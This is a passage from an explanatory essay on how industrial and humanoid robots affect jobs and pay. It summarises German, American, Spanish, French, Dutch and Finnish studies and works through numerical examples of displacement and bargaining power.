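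Councils made a difference only where employers could easily find replacements. When labour was scarce, workplaces without councils kept their workers too. This fits the explanation, since an employer that can't hire anyone has its own reasons not to let people go. Councils may therefore matter less as Germany's workforce ages and more if a recession makes workers easy to replace.

The study found no sign that works councils hindered robot purchases. Among workplaces that adopted robots, those with councils had about as many robots per worker as those without, but a larger share of theirs were big industrial machines that need a safety fence. They also trained more of their staff while the robots were arriving and hired fewer new people. Their lead in output per worker grew afterwards. One possible reason is that companies expecting to pay for displacing workers buy only robots that save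 enough to be worth it. These comparisons cover fewer than 300 workplaces, and the economists do not treat them as proof of cause.

The most convincing causal evidence concerns a different institution, the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees a company's managers. In many German companies, workers elect some of its members. A reform abolished mandatory worker seats for smaller stock corporations founded after August 1994, but older ones had to keep them. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared companies founded shortly before and after that date, which should otherwise have been much alike because the founding date decided which rule applied. As a check, they made the same comparison for limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

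Companies with worker directors had more capital, such as buildings and machinery, paid about the same wages, and had no lower revenue or employment. If worker directors had deterred investors or blocked labour-saving machines, these companies should have ended up with less capital.

The study measured capital in general and did not count robots. Worker directors in these companies held only a third of the board seats. They could learn about an investment early and argue against it, but the shareholders' representatives could outvote them. A works council deciding on head cameras has more power than these directors had, and employers might respond to it differently.

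## What happened to jobs and pay where factories installed robots

In Germany, robots changed which jobs people did more than how many jobs there were. Robots appear to have reduced regional employment in the United States, yet firms in Spain and France employed more people after buying them. Both results can be true, because a firm with robots can grow by taking business from firms without them.

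### How a firm can add jobs while its industry loses them

The garment factory in the earlier example had 100 workers, and robots took over a fifth of the labour in each shirt. If lower costs let it sell 15% more shirts, it employs 80 × 1.15 = 92 people. In general, a firm that starts with N workers, automates a share s of the labour in each product and raises its output by a share g ends up with this many workers:

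N × (1 − s) × (1 + g)

To keep everyone, g has to reach s / (1 − s), which is 25% here.

In this example, a rival also employs 100 people, starts with the same output and buys no robots. The table shows how jobs change when the robot firm's extra sales come from new customers and when they come from the rival.

| Robot firm's growth | Source of extra sales | Robot firm's jobs | Rival's jobs | Total |
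| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | New customers | 92 | 100 | 192 |
| 15% | The rival | 92 | 85 | 177 |
| 30% | New customers | 104 | 100 | 204 |
| 30% | The rival | 104 | 70 | 174 |

If the robot firm takes 30% of the rival's business instead of 15%, it employs more people but the industry employs fewer, because the robot firm needs a fifth less labour to fill each order it takes. A researcher who looked only at the two firms in the last row might conclude that robots create jobs, because employment grows by 4% at the robot firm and shrinks by 30% at its rival.

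### American regions, 1990 to 2007

Comparing regions avoids some of this problem, because a region's total includes jobs lost at local rivals. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. They had no count of the robots in each zone, so they estimated it from local industries, as Dauth and colleagues did for German counties. To filter out purely American causes, they used only the robot growth they could predict from the same industries in five European countries, which were ahead of the United States in robotics.

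The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. In an area with that increase, the share of people with a private-sector job fell by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and hourly wages fell by 0.77%, compared with an area that added none. The gap in exposure between Detroit and West Palm Beach, Florida, was about nine robots per thousand workers, which implies a difference of roughly four percentage points in employment.

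Only about a third of the six jobs lost per robot were in manufacturing. The rest were in businesses such as construction, shops and personal services. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute those losses to lower local spending, since people who lose their jobs cut back on things like haircuts and home repairs. Men lost more jobs than women, and no education group gained, not even people with a master's degree or doctorate.

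The figure of six jobs lost per robot comes from comparing one zone with others, so it leaves out the gains to people elsewhere from cheaper goods and higher profits. Using a model of trade between zones, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each robot eliminated 3.3 jobs nationally, or about 400,000 in total. One more robot per thousand workers lowered wages across the country by 0.42%. Imports from China reduced local employment about two and a half times as much as robots did.

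The lack of local robot counts is an obvious weakness. Acemoglu and Restrepo found more robot integrators, the firms that install and program robots, in the zones they considered exposed, but this is indirect evidence. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka also object in *Robots and Firms* (2020) that studies of this kind treat all firms in an industry as equally able and willing to adopt robots. A regional estimate could still be right, but it cannot show which firms gained or lost workers.

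The method would wrongly attribute the harm to robots if something else had hurt the same industries in America and Europe and led both to automate. This is less likely because exposed zones had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, and the results were similar without the car industry and after allowing for Chinese imports.

The estimates also depend on the period. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the data to 2014, the effect on employment was 40% smaller but the effect on wages was 40% larger. They suggest that some jobs may have come back as wages continued to adjust, so part of the recovery may have come from people accepting lower pay.

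The national estimate is less certain than the local ones because it needs more assumptions, for example that robots cut costs by about 30% and that each does the work of three people. Other reasonable values gave similar estimates, but they all relied on the same model of how zones trade with each other.

### Why studies of firms look more hopeful

Koch and colleagues used a survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers a year from 1990 to 2016. Among firms they could follow throughout, those that had adopted robots by 1998 employed over 50% more people by 2016, while those that never did employed over 20% fewer. But the firms that bought robots were already larger and more productive. For a fairer comparison, they gave more weight to firms without robots that resembled the adopters. They estimated that robots raised output by 20 to 25% within four years and employment by about 10%. If output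 rose by 25%, each product took about 12% less labour (1.10 / 1.25 = 0.88), but firms still employed more people because they produced more.

This 10% gain is relative to firms without robots, which may have been losing jobs because their competitors used robots. Koch and colleagues estimate that when robot firms make half of an industry's sales, the other firms lose 10% of their jobs. If a robot firm kept exactly 100 workers while a similar firm without robots fell from 100 to 90, the comparison would show robots raising employment by 11%, even though the robot firm had added no jobs.

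Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, measured the effect on rivals directly. Only 598 of the 55,390 French manufacturers they studied bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms employed a fifth of the workers. Their employment grew by 10.9% relative to other firms, on an average that counts every firm equally, regardless of size. When they gave larger firms more weight and accounted for competition, the gain was about 3.5%, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

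An increase of ten percentage points in robot adoption by a firm's competitors was associated with a 2.5% fall in the firm's employment. Across an industry, average robot adoption raised employment by 0.7% through adopters' growth and reduced it by 3.9% through their competitors' losses, a net fall of 3.2%. This estimate leaves out jobs that cheaper goods may have created in other industries. The adopters might also have grown without robots, in which case robots created even fewer jobs at those firms.

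The pattern was similar in the Netherlands, where robot adopters raised output by about 15% and total hours worked by 4.3% compared with similar firms, according to *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025). The firm in the opening example also grew by 15%, but it lost jobs because its robots took on a fifth of the work. The Dutch figures imply that each unit of output took only about 9% less labour, so the same growth was enough to raise employment. Firms without robots cut their hours by 6% where competitors' use of robots was substantially higher.

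Automation's apparent effect on jobs can depend on whether firms that automate are compared with other firms or with their own earlier growth. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), in *Firm-Level Automation*, found that Dutch firms that automated grew faster than firms that did not. This makes automation look good for jobs, partly because growing firms are more likely to automate. But the automating firms' employment growth slowed markedly around the time they automated, which suggests that automation slowed hiring.

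A Finnish study compared more similar firms, because all of them had applied for EU grants to buy machinery. Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants*, studied small and medium-sized manufacturers that applied between 1994 and 2018. They used software to analyse officials' written assessments and matched firms that won a grant with similar firms that did not. Winning a grant raised employment by 23%, and the shares of highly educated workers and production workers did not detectably change.

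These firms mostly used the money to expand. They gave expansion as an aim in 74% of applications and workforce-related reasons in only 14%. One piston maker bought a robot and a computer-controlled machine tool because, its chief executive said, "With the old technologies, we couldn't make these pistons". The firms' sales rose, but their productivity did not detectably change. In the formula above, s was close to zero, so jobs grew along with output.

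The grants averaged only €80,000 and went to firms making specialised products in small numbers. Hirvonen and colleagues warn against generalising from their result. A factory that sews the same shirt all year has much more repetitive work to automate. But the result shows that new machinery can create jobs for people without a degree when the employer uses it to make new products.

Based on these studies, workers at one factory have a reason to cooperate even if robots reduce jobs across the industry. If a rival is likely to get the robot anyway, helping their own employer adopt it first may protect their jobs, though workers elsewhere may lose theirs. But workers at the rival can reason the same way, and if both factories automate, neither gains an advantage.

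### Dutch workers, followed one by one

A firm can employ more people and still let go of those whose work it automates. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) tracked existing employees by linking Dutch firms' spending on automation to workers' records from 2000 to 2016. The data covered automation of any kind, not just robots, in all private industries except finance.

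Bessen, Goos and colleagues reported in *Automatic Reaction* (2023) that after a firm automated, its existing workers became more likely to leave. Over five years, the existing workers lost an average total of 10% of one year's earnings, or €4,000 for someone earning €40,000 a year. Rates of pay hardly changed, so most of the loss came from working less. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only part of it.

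A few workers could have lost much more than this average. If one worker in twenty lost two full years' earnings and the other nineteen lost nothing, the average would also be 10% of a year's earnings. In the published 2025 version of the study, Bessen and colleagues found larger losses at smaller firms and among older and middle-educated workers. They found no such losses when firms invested in computers. Automation also displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs do, and more gradually.

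Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen studied robots specifically and separated workers by the kind of job they did. They used import records to identify 218 industrial firms that bought robots between 2009 and 2020. The table shows how hourly pay changed after a firm adopted robots, under three definitions of the workers whose tasks a robot might take over.

| Workers most exposed to robots | Their pay, comparing different people | Their pay, following the same people | Other workers' pay, following the same people |
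| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual workers in routine jobs | −5.4% | −0.8% | +1.5% |
| Workers in jobs such as welding, painting or assembly | −6.1% | −1.4% | +1.4% |
| Workers with at most about ten years of schooling | −6.9% | −1.3% | +1.8% |

The figures that track the same people over time are a better guide to how robots affect pay than those that compare different people. Firms that bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs robots could not do, so comparisons between different people partly reflect that earning potential rather than the effect of robots.

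None of the three losses in the middle column is clearly different from zero. There is stronger evidence that exposed workers fell behind others at the same firm. Their hourly pay dropped by 2.3 to 3.4% relative to these colleagues. They also worked about 3% fewer hours, and their total income fell by about 1.5%, which would cost someone on €35,000 about €525 a year. Women and workers aged 55 or over did worse than others.

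These results fit fairly well with those of Bessen and colleagues, who saw little change in rates of pay. If pay rises for some workers and falls for others, the average can stay about the same.

Neither study shows how long the losses last. Bessen and colleagues followed workers for five years. Acemoglu and colleagues had only twelve years of data, so they focused on the first year after adoption and say they could not estimate long-term effects. Dutch law makes dismissal difficult, so exposed workers might lose more in a country such as the United States, where dismissal is usually easier.

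Workers could lose income even if their own employer had no robots. In industries where firms with robots had a share of sales about 11 percentage points higher, exposed workers at other firms had about 4.6% less income relative to their colleagues. Exposed workers whose own employer adopted robots lost 1.5%, although the two figures are not directly comparable. Workers who keep a robot out of their factory by refusing to help with it can therefore still earn less because a competitor has one.

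### Pay when the robot is only a threat

The option to buy a robot may let an employer hold down wages even if it doesn't buy one. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2024) models an economy in which firms can automate instead of hiring. An earlier draft, *Robots or Workers?*, explains that this option gives a firm more bargaining power against job seekers and keeps wages down when the economy is growing.

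Suppose a new employee would bring in $70,000 a year for a firm and could get $40,000 elsewhere. If the two sides split the $30,000 difference equally, the wage is $55,000. Now suppose the firm could instead install a robot that would earn it $10,000 a year after all costs. It will hire the person only if doing so earns it at least $10,000. That leaves $20,000 to split, so the wage falls to $50,000 even though the firm hasn't bought the robot.

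The threat can also keep workers from benefiting much when business improves. If higher prices raise the value of the person's work to $80,000, the wage without the robot option rises by $5,000, to $60,000. But if the profit from using the robot also rises, to $18,000, the wage becomes $51,000, only $1,000 more than before. The option to automate can also encourage a firm to advertise more jobs, because an unfilled position is worth more if a robot could fill it later. In the model, the threat lowers pay without necessarily reducing the number of jobs.

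Leduc and Liu say that this mechanism is consistent with empirical evidence and helps explain why employment varies so much more than wages. But a model can match such patterns even if its mechanism is wrong, and it cannot show that employers actually made the threat.

In France, output per hour rose by about 9.5% at firms that adopted robots, but hourly pay rose by only 0.9%, about a tenth as much. When firms become more productive for other reasons, such as obtaining a patent, pay typically rises about 35% as much as productivity, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. Weaker bargaining power could explain the difference. So could robots doing work that people used to do, which reduces demand for their labour however well they bargain.

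The Dutch workers whose employers had no robots are a closer test, because for them a robot was only a possibility. Their pay fell relative to their colleagues' when competitors automated, as the model would predict. But their employers were also losing business to those competitors and needed less of their labour. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need cases where a robot became available but had not yet affected anyone's sales.

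The job seekers in the model also bargain individually, so they can't stop production. Hyundai's workers could do so before any robot was ready to replace them, which is why they won higher pay in 2026 despite the company's plans for Atlas.

### Humanoids in a South Carolina factory

Humanoid robots are too new for studies like these, but a factory in South Carolina gives an early sign of what may happen. The German car-parts maker Schaeffler uses Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, to carry 25-pound baskets of metal parts from a press to a conveyor belt there. The person who used to do this became a supervisor, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, an article based on reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

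Digit works two four-hour shifts a day, behind a plexiglass barrier because it cannot yet detect people nearby. Agility says each robot costs $10 to $25 an hour, while an entry-level job at the factory pays $20. Over eight hours, the robot costs $80 to $200 and a person earns $160 in wages. At $200, Schaeffler would save money only if benefits and other employment costs added more than $40 a day to those wages. With savings this small, the productivity effect would be weak.

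The promotion helped one worker, but it does not show that the factory kept the same number of jobs. Schaeffler might otherwise have hired someone new to carry the baskets. If so, the person who lost out was an applicant who never worked there, as with many of the missing factory jobs in Germany. Promotions also become harder to repeat as the number of robots grows. Schaeffler plans to use hundreds of humanoids in the United States and Europe by 2030 and is unlikely to need hundreds of extra supervisors.

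A McKinsey consultant quoted in the article estimated that around 200 humanoids were working in factories. He expected 5 million by 2040, without a substantial fall in manufacturing employment. If each one eliminated 3.3 jobs, as Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated for earlier robots in the United States, 5 million would eliminate 16.5 million jobs. That figure is not a forecast, because it applies an estimate for industrial robots, which are mostly fast and often specialised, to machines that may do less than one person's work. Acemoglu and Restrepo also caution that the effects may change once robots are common.

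### Robots that engineers programmed

Engineers and technicians programmed most of the robots in these studies, so the results do not isolate the effect of workers demonstrating tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that about two-thirds of a robot's cost goes to the specialists who install, program and maintain it. Some painters and welders probably guided a robot through its task, as at Trallfa, but import records and industry counts do not show which robots were trained this way. Even at Schaeffler, Agility's engineers set up Digit's tasks on site, and the company has revealed little about how it trained the robot.

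Robots that learn from workers' demonstrations could make these effects larger. Suppose a robot costs $150,000 to install, including $100,000 for specialists, and saves $50,000 a year in wages, so it pays for itself in three years. If demonstrations halve the specialists' bill, the total falls to $100,000 and the robot pays for itself in two years. Small firms that could not afford the old robots might then buy one. Cheaper robots would also lower prices more. Both the displacement effect and the productivity effect could therefore grow, but the older studies cannot show which would grow faster.

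Robots trained by workers may also put different jobs at risk. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, carmakers used 38% of all robots, while textile firms bought few, so the American results are a poor guide to what would happen if robots learned to sew. To measure the effect of workers' demonstrations, economists would need to know which robots learned from workers and compare them with robots that engineers had programmed for similar jobs.
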